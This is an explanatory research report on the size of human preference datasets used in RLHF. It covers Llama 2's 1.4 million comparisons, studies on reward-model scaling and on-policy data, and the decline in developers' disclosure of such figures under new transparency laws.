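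The team then repeated the training with a base model already trained on the 15 million forum pairs. This raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices by 1.9 points with HelpSteer2 but by only 0.8 points with the largest dataset, so the earlier training partly made up for a shortage of comparisons.

Both explanations seem partly right. Careful labels and modern responses accounted for much of HelpSteer2's success, and stronger base models raised its scores further. Neither test shows how well a million comparisons as good as HelpSteer2's would work, or whether 10,000 would have been enough for the weaker base models of 2022.

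### Accuracy and the quality of the final model

Developers want accurate reward models because they want better chat models. Meta expected any gain in reward-model accuracy to directly improve the chat model, other things being equal. But during the chat model's training, the reward model has to identify the best of many responses, including unusual ones that annotators never compared. Its average accuracy on ordinary pairs may be a poor measure of how well it does this.

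Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured the quality of the selected responses directly. They replaced human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true quality of each response. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by the large model. For each of 128 new prompts, a small model chose the best of up to 8,192 responses, and the researchers recorded how much higher the large model scored that response than an average one.

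Theory led them to expect the gain to grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They derived an upper limit for it:

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ is the spread in quality between responses, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. K measures how far the trained model may move from the original one, a distance that the penalty in RLHF also limits.

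M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives average quality at best. The model's gain is therefore limited to that of the best of the 2pM responses. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of n responses is about σ√(2 ln n) above average, which grows very slowly with n. In the simplest case, where every response suits every prompt and K is large, going from 64,832 to 1,418,091 comparisons raises this limit by only 12%.

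The experiments fit this prediction closely. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and only 57% for a straight line. The first two are hard to tell apart because they differ so little over this range. Every doubling of M adds the same amount with a plain logarithm, but with the square root, the doubling from 150,000 to 300,000 adds about three quarters as much as the one from 600 to 1,200. For the two larger reward models, the square root fit significantly better when the labels had no errors. When the researchers added random errors that changed about a third of the labels, the gain still grew in roughly the same way.

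This is better evidence about selected responses than an accuracy figure, but no people judged the responses, and the largest dataset covered only 1,000 prompts. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a chat model. Based on their theory, Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the model move further from its starting point as the dataset grows, because with too little data, further optimization only exploits the reward model's mistakes.

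Other experiments show that the benefit to the final model depends on more than the reward model. *WorldPM* used reward models to pick the best of 64 responses to each prompt in Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, and had an AI judge score the results. Training the reward model on 800,000 pairs instead of 7,000 raised the score from 65.9 to 72.4 when both the reward model and the model writing the responses had 7 billion parameters. When both had 72 billion, the score rose only from 88.5 to 90.4.

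The training method matters too. When Wang, Dong and colleagues used their HelpSteer2 reward model for reinforcement learning, the chat model's results on Arena Hard improved slightly, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. Training the chat model directly on the HelpSteer2 pairs, then on pairs chosen by the reward model, raised that score to 0.63. Much of the chat model's quality came from its earlier supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 conversations, most of them synthetic. NVIDIA later had clearer success with reinforcement learning. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that using it with the improved reward model took a version of Llama 3.1 to first place on three automatic chat benchmarks in October 2024.

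A reward model's scores can also exaggerate the improvement in the chat model. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They used one to train a chat model and the other to check the results. The two gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training scored the chat model higher. When crowdworkers later compared successive versions of Anthropic's chat model, they found less improvement than the preference model had predicted.

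## Why did developers need new comparisons for each model?

A reward model learns from one model's responses, but training then changes how that model responds. The reward model's scores are less reliable on the new responses. Anthropic and Meta therefore kept collecting comparisons of their latest models' responses, a practice supported by experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic. This explains why Meta collected comparisons week after week, but not why the total reached 1.4 million.

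### How a reward model goes out of date

Suppose an early chat model writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and annotators choose a 100-word answer over a 50-word one 73% of the time because extra words at this length usually add useful detail. The reward model learns to add one point for every 50 words, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the chat model's answers grow to several hundred words, many of them padding. The reward model now scores a 400-word answer four points above a 200-word one and predicts that annotators will choose it 98% of the time, but they choose it 30% of the time. If training continues, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

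Comparisons between 200-word and 400-word answers would fix this. A million more comparisons of the early model's answers would not help, because longer answers really were better among those answers.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the same point mathematically. It assumes that a reward model can only approximate human preferences, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the training dataset. Once the chat model writes different responses, a different approximation is best, and even unlimited comparisons of the old responses may not lead to it.

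RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model slows this process, but it also limits how much the chat model can improve. New comparisons let the chat model move further from the starting model.

### Tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

In their 2019 experiments with GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting the same number of labels. In the offline version, annotators judged only the original model's responses. In the online version, they also judged responses from the model in training. The number of labels the team required before training example n was

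l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

where N₀ is the number collected before training, N is the final number, and 2,000,000 is the number of training examples. Halfway through training, the team already had three quarters of the additional labels.

For Reddit summaries, annotators preferred the online model 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results. The table gives 65% for news articles. Each result comes from 1,024 texts with three annotators per text, so random variation in the texts can't explain the preference for the online model. Random variation between training runs is a bigger concern, because the team didn't have the resources to repeat the runs. In the same table, a Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except as noise. The results for online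 collection were somewhat further from 50% and favored it on both kinds of text, so its advantage is probably real, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

For the style tasks, online collection made no difference. With 5,000 labels each, annotators preferred the offline model to the online one 50% of the time for happiness and 48% for descriptiveness. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because the style tasks need very little data. A language model has already learned a lot about what cheerful text looks like, so a reward model built from it may still work when the responses change.

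The models in Anthropic's test were more like modern chat models. Bai and colleagues had found that their preference models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring responses. About once a week for five weeks, they trained the best chat model they could and had crowdworkers compare its responses. They added these comparisons to the existing ones and trained new preference and chat models. Because RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, the researchers had crowdworkers talk to several versions at once.

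Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained only on the older, static data. This comparison was not quite fair, however, because the newer models had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter models, trained only for helpfulness with identical settings:

- One used about 44,000 base comparisons, all between responses from the model available at the start of the project.
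- The other used the same number in total, with about 15,000 each from the base, rejection-sampling and online parts of the dataset.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, though the margin appears only in a graph. The experiment rules out dataset size as the explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data (comparisons of the latest models' responses). Only a third of the mixture came from models trained with RLHF. Another third came from rejection sampling, which had also improved responses, so better responses from any source might have helped as much. Bai and colleagues also note that their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later comparisons may have been more careful.

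### Meta's reason and OpenAI's counterexamples

Meta's stated reason for renewing its data is the one in the invented example. As Llama 2-Chat improved, its responses changed, and *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly if it has not been trained on the new kind of response. Meta therefore considered it important to collect comparisons of responses from the latest version before each new round of training. It saw no sign that its reward models' scores were diverging from those of a more general reward model, and suggested that the repeated updates may have prevented this.

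Meta did not test what would have happened without new comparisons. Its closest evidence is a check of a public reward model from the Open Assistant project, which had not been trained on Meta's comparisons:

| Reward model | Accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Accuracy on Meta's helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 72.0% | 63.2% |

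Meta's model and the Open Assistant model both did worse on Meta's data than on Anthropic's, but Meta's model led by 9 points on Meta's data and only 4 on Anthropic's. This fits Meta's explanation, though the Open Assistant model was also much smaller and was trained on judgments from people who followed different guidelines.

OpenAI's successful projects show that a developer can collect new comparisons less often. Stiennon and colleagues switched from continuous collection to large batches and trained only four successive reward models on the Reddit data. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, most of the ranked responses came from models trained only to imitate demonstrations, yet the resulting reward model was good enough to train it. Neither project compared its method with more frequent collection, so newer responses might still have helped. Both also relied on the penalty for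 drifting from the original model. Anthropic's penalty was so weak that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary, which presumably made new comparisons more important.

Old comparisons also keep some of their value. Anthropic and Meta kept their old comparisons and added new ones. Nearly all of Anthropic's data came from 52-billion-parameter models. The same data also improved models more than fifty times smaller, though their training was less stable. Meta used rejection sampling only with its largest model, then trained the smaller ones on the selected responses, so it didn't need a separate set of comparisons for every size.

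### Recent evidence on on-policy data

In the 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes the need for on-policy preference data as an assumption that "is not well documented". He supports it mainly by citing the repeated rounds of training used for early versions of Claude and Llama 2, and research that found on-policy data especially important for effective RLHF.

A newer experiment suggests that the benefit of new comparisons could be large. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice between two responses for each. Their offline method took every response from the original model. Their new method updated both the reward model and the chat model after every 64 choices. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method's results with 200,000.

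This result is limited evidence about human comparisons for two reasons. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices instead of people. The new method also had other improvements, such as selecting pairs of responses about which the reward model was uncertain, so on-policy data accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in the data needed. The team predicts that a million choices would be as effective as a billion offline ones, but this extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 it tested.

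If the result holds for human annotators, on-policy data should reduce the number of comparisons needed to reach a given quality. Developers have to keep collecting new comparisons, but that does not by itself require an enormous dataset.

Other researchers have tried to avoid collecting new comparisons at all. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones but give each a weight:

w = ( π_new(chosen | x) · π_new(rejected | x) ) / ( π_old(chosen | x) · π_old(rejected | x) )

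The π terms are the probabilities that the new and old models write each response to prompt x. If the new model is three times as likely as the old one to write each response in a pair, that comparison counts nine times as much. The reward model then learns mainly from pairs that resemble the new model's responses. Without any new labels, this worked better than standard RLHF on Reddit summaries and a chatbot dataset. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also reports faster training when the reward model continually adapts to the current model's responses.

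Weighting usually increases random error, however, because a few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate the result. It also can't supply judgments about responses that the old model almost never wrote. In the invented example, if the dataset had no 400-word answers, there would be no comparisons of them to weight more heavily.

### What else made the datasets larger

No developer measured how much each cause added to its total. The order in this table, from the largest likely effect on Llama 2's count to the smallest, is therefore an inference:

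| Cause | Documented or inferred | Likely effect on the number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Buying more data while accuracy was still rising | Meta documents both trends, but the link between them is inferred | Probably the largest |
| A wider range of tasks | Inferred | Probably large, but nobody has measured it |
| Moving effort from demonstrations to comparisons | Documented by Meta | Perhaps up to a fifth of the total |
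| Renewal for new models | Documented by Anthropic and Meta | Explains repeated collection, but not the size of the batches |
| Separate safety data | Documented by Anthropic and Meta | About a tenth of the total |
| Longer dialogues | Documented by Meta | Little, because they mainly added text |

Meta collected far more comparisons than it needed just to keep its data current with each new model. Anthropic's online phase averaged about 4,400 comparisons a week. At that rate, 14 weeks would have produced about 62,000, or 4% of Meta's total. Meta kept adding annotators, and its reward models were still becoming more accurate when collection ended. It probably kept expanding the dataset because it expected more data to help.

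So much data may have been useful because models had to handle a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's style tasks needed only 5,000 choices each, and its Reddit model only had to summarize posts. A chat model has to handle advice, stories, factual questions and much else, and comparisons of summaries may teach a reward model little about poems. Meta chose comparisons over longer rankings partly to get more varied prompts. But InstructGPT also covered many tasks, with only 33,207 prompts, so variety can't explain all the growth.

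Meta found that public collections of demonstrations lacked variety and quality, and that using fewer but better examples of its own improved results. When its team examined 180 examples closely, the model's responses were often as good as the human-written ones. Meta concluded from this small, informal check that annotators' time would be better spent on comparisons, and it stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540.

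Many on the Llama 2 team initially preferred demonstrations to comparisons because each demonstration contains more information. *Llama 2* gives two reasons why comparisons turned out to be more useful. Annotators differ in how well they write, and a model that imitates them learns from their worst answers too. Imitation also limits the model to what the best annotators can write, while comparisons don't.

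By a rough calculation, this shift could have given Meta's annotators time for about 260,000 more comparisons, or 18% of Meta's total. Scialom, who led the work on Llama 2, recalled in his 2024 interview that he first planned to collect about 100,000 demonstrations. If Meta would otherwise have collected that many, the shift saved its annotators from writing about 72,000. The calculation uses the speeds OpenAI measured for book summaries, 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison. Chat responses may take different amounts of time, so this is only an illustration. The shift also had a lasting effect because, as Lambert points out, demonstrations don't have to come from the current model, so a developer can reuse them with a new base model more easily than comparisons.

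Separate safety data added to the total but can't explain the growth since HH-RLHF. Red-teaming comparisons made up 27% of Anthropic's dataset, while safety comparisons were probably about a tenth of Meta's. If so, Meta had about 1.28 million helpfulness comparisons, nearly 11 times Anthropic's 118,000.

Longer dialogues explain even less of the growth in dataset size. A conversation with a choice at every turn yields more comparisons than a single question, which may help explain why chat datasets are larger than OpenAI's Reddit summarization dataset. But Anthropic's conversations already had about as many comparisons each as Meta's, and Meta's effort to collect longer conversations mostly gave annotators more text to read.

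Money and the supply of annotators limited how many comparisons a developer could collect. In his blog post on *Llama 2*, Lambert, an outsider, gave two estimates of what its preference data cost, about $25 million and more than $8 million, or about $18 and $6 per comparison. Interconnects' *the state of post training 2025* puts all of Llama 2's training after the base model at about $10–20 million, including staff and computing, which is hard to reconcile with $25 million for preference data alone. Even a developer with enough money may have to wait, because vendors have a limited number of annotators and schedule work in popular fields weeks ahead. According to Lambert's textbook, a smaller contract of about $500,000 might provide weekly deliveries for six weeks. At $6 to $18 each, that would buy roughly 28,000 to 83,000 comparisons, and the developer would probably have to discard some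 poor early ones.

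## What have other developers and Meta itself reported since 2023?

Meta has not published a total number of comparisons for Llama 3 or Llama 4. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) also found no totals for later versions of GPT or Claude, or for any version of Google's Gemini and Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Developers still report the size of some datasets they release, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which has 10,681 human-rated pairs. For the models in Chalkidis's audit, however, developers have published only percentages, mixed totals and general descriptions since Llama 2.

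### GPT-4 came before Llama 2

OpenAI had stopped giving such figures by March 2023, when its GPT-4 report withheld the details of how it built its training data. Meta published its count of 1.4 million comparisons four months later, which made Llama 2 an exception among the leading chat models at the time.

In passages of the GPT-4 report that Chalkidis quotes, OpenAI wrote that it collected additional labeled comparisons to train its reward models. It described the annotation briefly, referring back to its earlier work. OpenAI also created synthetic comparisons to reduce closed-domain hallucinations, which are claims a model adds when it should rely only on a text it was given, and mixed them with the reward model's other data. Even a published total for GPT-4 might therefore have combined human judgments with pairs that a model produced.

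### What Llama 3's 10 million examples could be

Meta released the first Llama 3 models on April 18, 2024, nine months after Llama 2. In the model card, a short document that accompanies a release, Meta wrote that the fine-tuning data included public instruction datasets and "over 10M human-annotated examples". The card doesn't give separate counts for comparisons, demonstrations and other kinds of annotation.

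In the data tables of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers, an "example" has only one response, so one comparison makes two examples. If the word means the same thing in the Llama 3 card, its 10 million examples correspond to at most 5 million comparisons, or 3.5 times Llama 2's total. If each example were a full comparison, Llama 3 would have had about seven times as many as Llama 2. Any demonstrations or safety labels among the examples would lower the number of comparisons in either case. It is also unclear from the card whether Meta included the comparisons it had already collected for Llama 2.

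Demonstrations are probably not a large part of the total. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, lists the main sources of supervised fine-tuning data as responses that Llama models wrote to annotators' prompts, synthetic data, and only "small amounts of human-curated data". However, the paper describes the updated Llama 3.1 models, whose training data may have differed from that of the April release.

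Meta could have collected about 10 million comparisons in the time available. The last weekly batch for Llama 2 had 249,356 comparisons, and about 39 weeks passed between the two releases. At that rate, Meta would have collected 9.8 million without hiring more annotators. This shows only that the largest interpretation is possible, because Meta hasn't said whether it kept collecting at that pace, or for how long.

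### Percentages without a total

The Llama 3 paper has a table of preference data much like the one for Llama 2, but with percentages in place of counts:

| Kind of data | Share of comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 4.1 | 1,000 | 271 |
| Coding | 6.9% | 3.2 | 1,621 | 463 |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 1.8 | 1,299 | 421 |
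| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 1.6 | 708 | 130 |
| All | 100% | 3.8 | 1,042 | 284 |

About 18% of the comparisons were in the last three categories. According to Scialom, Llama 2 had no annotations for code, reasoning or other languages. The percentages show the wider range of tasks but not how it affected the size of the dataset. The coding share would be about 98,000 comparisons if Llama 3 had only as many comparisons as Llama 2, and about 347,000 if it had 5 million.

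Meta cites longer prompts and responses as a sign that Llama 3 trained on more complex tasks than Llama 2. The average response grew by 21%, from 234 tokens to 284. But responses in the last Llama 2 batch already averaged 259 tokens, and those in Llama 3's general English data averaged 271, so responses in ordinary English conversations had barely grown since the end of the Llama 2 collection. Much of the remaining increase came from code and other languages, where responses were far longer.

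The collection method had also changed in ways that would make a total harder to compare with Llama 2's. Annotators again chose between responses from two different models and graded their preference on four levels. But they could then improve the chosen response, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. Some of the data therefore ranks three responses: the edited one, the chosen one and the rejected one. Such a ranking gives three pairs, although the annotator compared only two responses. If f is the share of comparisons with an edited response, then

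ranked pairs = comparisons × (1 + 2f)

If annotators had edited half of the chosen responses, counting pairs would double the size of the dataset. The paper doesn't report how often they did this.

Meta also stopped training on close comparisons, which it had kept for Llama 2, and used only those in which the annotator rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". Meta may therefore have paid for many more comparisons than it used, but the paper gives neither number.

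The Llama 3 paper does describe how Meta used the comparisons. Meta was still collecting new ones in 2024, as it had for Llama 2, and did so in each of six rounds of post-training. It trained a reward model on the suitable comparisons from all rounds so far, then used that model to select the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Meta also used the comparisons for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the chat model to favor chosen responses over rejected ones without a reward model's scores. For DPO it relied mainly on the newest batches, because they came from models similar to the one being trained.

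The Llama 3 paper's statement that "most of our training data is model-generated" refers to who wrote the text, not who judged it. Models also wrote both responses in each Llama 2 comparison, and people still chose between responses for Llama 3. The paper's largest synthetic figure, over 2.7 million coding examples, counts supervised fine-tuning data rather than preferences.

For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta published a model card but no technical report. According to Chalkidis, the card mentions "human-generated data from our vendors" combined with synthetic data, but gives no amount for either. Less than two years earlier, Meta had published a table of 14 weekly batches for Llama 2.

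### An audit of six model families

Chalkidis audited documents from about three years on GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, including papers, technical reports and system cards, to learn how developers choose the values they train models on and what data they use. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family, most of them about the goals of training, the annotators and the handling of the data. The eighth is how much human preference data the developer collected, and in particular whether it was thousands or millions of samples.

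| Model family | Volume in the audit | Other information on human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | About 51,000 prompts for InstructGPT | "Additional" comparisons for GPT-4, with no number |
| Claude | About 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF | Some non-English feedback for Claude 2, with no number |
| Llama | About 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 | Larger datasets for Llama 3, with no number |
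| Gemini | None | Raters gave preferences between responses |
| Gemma | None | Raters' preferences trained a reward model |
| Qwen | None | Annotators ranked several responses for Qwen 2 |

Chalkidis also graded the answers from 0, for no information, to 4, for complete information that meets the standards of open science. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever disclosed high-quality information, in their early projects. Disclosure fell sharply or stopped for later models.

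The audit makes several errors about dataset sizes. Bai and colleagues' paper gives counts for both the helpfulness and the red-teaming data, but the audit says they do not state how much data they collected and takes its figure of 160,000 from the released dataset. The audit also omits the 10 million examples reported on the Llama 3 card. Its list of models dates GPT-4 to November 2023, which would wrongly place OpenAI's decision to withhold details after Llama 2.

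The summary makes a more important error when it puts the early projects at 50,000 to 200,000 pairs. The lower figure appears to be the number of InstructGPT prompts, including those set aside for validation, and each prompt yields several ranked pairs. Chalkidis also finds it unclear how OpenAI collected preferences from customers without training them. Customers wrote prompts, but the preferences came from annotators whom OpenAI hired to rank the responses.

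The summary then states that later projects grew to millions of pairs, with Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 as its examples. But the audit's entry for Qwen gives no volume, and its description of Qwen 2 shows why a count of pairs might not be a count of human judgments. Alibaba first trained on an existing preference dataset. Then a reward model created more pairs by picking the best and worst of the chat model's new responses. A developer can produce any number of pairs this way without asking anyone to compare them. Among the six families, the audit therefore supports a count of over a million human comparisons only for Llama 2.

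These mistakes affect the audit's account of growth more than its finding about disclosure, which is limited by the audit's coverage. The audit leaves out Mistral because Mistral's documents barely discuss the subject, and it doesn't cover DeepSeek, Kimi or OLMo. Its latest version is from September 2025, so it also omits later models.

Chalkidis raises the possibility that the newest models use no human preference data, since documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 don't explain how training uses it. But the lack of a count is weak evidence of this, at least for Anthropic, which evidently kept collecting human judgments without publishing how many. Its report on Claude 3 lists "selecting preferred model outputs" among the tasks of its data workers, and the audit found a similar statement for Claude 4. In a notice about model training, Anthropic also describes human reviewers who evaluate several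 responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

### Falling scores for transparency

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a broader measure of openness, also fell. It scores AI developers on 100 indicators, which range from training data to energy use and the effects of their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score dropped from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (the abstract gives 40). This reversed most of the improvement since the first edition in 2023, when the average was 37.

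The 2024 and 2025 scores aren't fully comparable because the team changed the indicators for the first time. It added new topics and, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*'s website, made several indicators stricter so that companies would have to provide more useful information. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore receive a lower score.

The companies in the index also changed. Four of the 13 companies in 2025 were new, and all scored below average: DeepSeek received 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The newcomers contributed 86 of the 529 total points, so the other nine companies averaged 443 / 9, or about 49. Leaving out the newcomers reduces the drop from 17 points to about 9. Even this comparison is rough, because the 2024 average included five companies that the team didn't score in 2025.

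Some of the decline is still real, as Wan and colleagues found companies that no longer disclosed facts they had disclosed in earlier years. Companies also cooperated less: 74% of those contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report about their practices, compared with 30% in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, about half, while OpenAI's fell by 14 and Anthropic's by only 5. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

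The index does not measure whether developers publish the number of comparisons. Three of the 2025 indicators deal directly with data that people create for training:

- whether the developer names its five largest sources of new human-generated data
- what instructions it gives the people who produce the data
- how it pays and protects these workers, and where they live

Another indicator covers the total size of the training data. A developer could satisfy all four indicators without publishing its number of comparisons, and a developer that published only that number might not earn any points. The index therefore supports Chalkidis's general finding of less openness, but it can't show which companies stopped publishing their comparison counts.

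### California's law on training data

Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish information about the data behind their generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. According to LawAI, a research institute, the law covers fine-tuning as well as earlier training, and developers may give the size of the data as a range or an estimate. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, also requires developers to describe the types of labels in labeled datasets, which include preference datasets.

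The first disclosures revealed very little about human preference datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both listed broad categories of data, including data from human evaluators, but named no specific datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions such data only as information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It doesn't mention comparisons or labels, and its only figure for size is "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video.

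That figure is too imprecise to show the size of a preference dataset. Llama 2's comparisons contain about 708 million tokens, or 0.07% of one trillion, so OpenAI could have reported the same figure whether it used ten times as many comparisons as Meta or none.

The law puts little pressure on developers to be more exact. Davis+Gilbert, another law firm, notes that it sets no specific penalty for those who fail to comply. Google also posted its documentation by the deadline, while xAI sued the state's attorney general, arguing that the law is unconstitutional.

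### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so it includes human comparisons.

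The form covers human and AI preferences in separate sections. Datasets that a provider pays people to label belong under "other sources of data", together with human data for reinforcement learning. The provider states whether it used any such sources and, if so, describes them in words. AI feedback belongs in the section on synthetic data, where the provider names the models that produced it. Providers aren't asked for an amount in either section. According to the notice, they also don't have to disclose the exact mix of their data sources.

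On the form, developers report size only as a total for each type of content, such as text or images. For text, they choose from three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. At Llama 2's average of about 500 tokens per comparison, a developer would need 20 billion comparisons to reach 10 trillion tokens. The range for a large language model therefore depends almost entirely on data other than preference comparisons.

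OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, dated September 2, 2026, shows how little detail a provider may give. OpenAI selected the top range for text. In the section that covers human labeling, it wrote that it and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks. Its only example is data representing real-world office and professional work, created with experienced professionals. This data might include comparisons, demonstrations or both, and OpenAI left the optional comments field blank. The section on synthetic data is more specific, naming GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as models that generated some of it. But OpenAI doesn't state whether any of these models also judged responses.

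Providers were also slow to publish their summaries. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from August 2, 2026. Models on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. In a December 2025 opinion piece, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future complained that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models still had no meaningful summaries. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated July 29 and 30, 2026, just before enforcement began.

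By August 7, AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 were missing. The 38 it had evaluated mostly earned a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Providers often left out details that the form requests, such as the websites they had collected data from. Among Chinese developers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which develops Kimi, so the EU rules had not yet produced even a general description of human labeling for their models.

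## Why did most developers stop giving figures?

Competition is the best-supported explanation and the main one that developers themselves have given. OpenAI cited it in March 2023 when it withheld the details of GPT-4's training, and xAI made a similar argument in court in December 2025. AI feedback, automatic checks and a new style of documentation probably made dataset sizes easier to leave out, but each came too late or explains too little to be the main cause. Developers kept collecting human comparisons, and Anthropic still listed this work among its annotators' tasks in September 2026.

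### What developers have said

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave no details about the model's size, computing power, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge the week the report came out that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.

Safety concerns do little to justify withholding the number of comparisons. Knowing whether OpenAI used 300,000 comparisons or a million would hardly help someone build a similar model without its safeguards, though a full description of the training method might.

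xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has been more explicit about data. In its lawsuit against California's law on training data, it called training datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The complaint also covers dataset sizes. As Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports, xAI argued that disclosing them could help rivals copy its training strategy.

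xAI objected even though the law, AB 2013, accepts ranges instead of exact sizes. A federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). In mid-2026, CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later that year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

A company that challenges a disclosure law has reason to call everything the law covers a trade secret, so xAI may have overstated how much it values each item. Neither OpenAI nor xAI was writing specifically about preference data.

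### What each explanation predicts

With so little direct evidence, the explanations have to be judged by how well they fit what developers did. This table shows what one would expect if each were the main reason, and when it could have begun to matter:

| Explanation | What developers would do | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Withhold other training details too, once their chat models compete for customers | Late 2022 |
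| AI feedback | Report fewer human comparisons, or none | December 2022 |
| Verifiable rewards | Report fewer human comparisons, or none | Late 2024 |
| Mixed kinds of data | Give separate counts, or explain why they can't | Gradually, from 2023 |
| System cards instead of research papers | Omit the count from system cards but include it in papers | 2023 |
| Scrutiny of working conditions | Hide pay, locations and vendors first | 2023 |
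| Vendor contracts | Withhold the data but publish the count | Before 2022 |

### Competition fits the timing

OpenAI published figures for InstructGPT eight months before it launched ChatGPT, and withheld the figures for GPT-4 less than four months after the launch. Anthropic published counts in December 2022, three months before it released the first Claude, and Chalkidis's audit found no counts for later versions. Meta gave away Llama 2's weights instead of selling access, so it had less to lose by publishing a total in July 2023.

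The size of a preference dataset was also useful information for rivals at the time. Scialom's team at Meta, for instance, began work on Llama 2 without knowing even roughly how many annotations it would need.

Keeping the size of a preference dataset secret became less useful once Meta had published its own figure. Any developer could then see that 1.4 million comparisons were enough for a good chat model. If each doubling of the data adds only about one point to a reward model's accuracy, a rival would learn little from the exact total for a newer model. But a company that withholds its whole training method withholds this figure too, without having to decide whether it is worth protecting.

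Developers have also become secretive about things that have nothing to do with human feedback. Neither AI feedback nor criticism of annotators' working conditions can explain this, which favors a general explanation like competition. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. AI21 Labs, which scored well overall, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

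Still, competition doesn't force a company to withhold information. IBM, which also has competitors, scored 95 out of 100. Among developers that release their models' weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much a company prioritizes transparency. Competition also doesn't easily explain why Meta published a total for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3, since it released the weights of both. Perhaps Meta became more protective as its models caught up with the leaders, but it has not said so.

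Companies may also see little to gain from being open. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low score but have no incentive to earn a high one. Smaller companies may follow their lead. According to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), many developers appeared to be waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to respond to the California law, and will probably model their own disclosures on what those two disclose.

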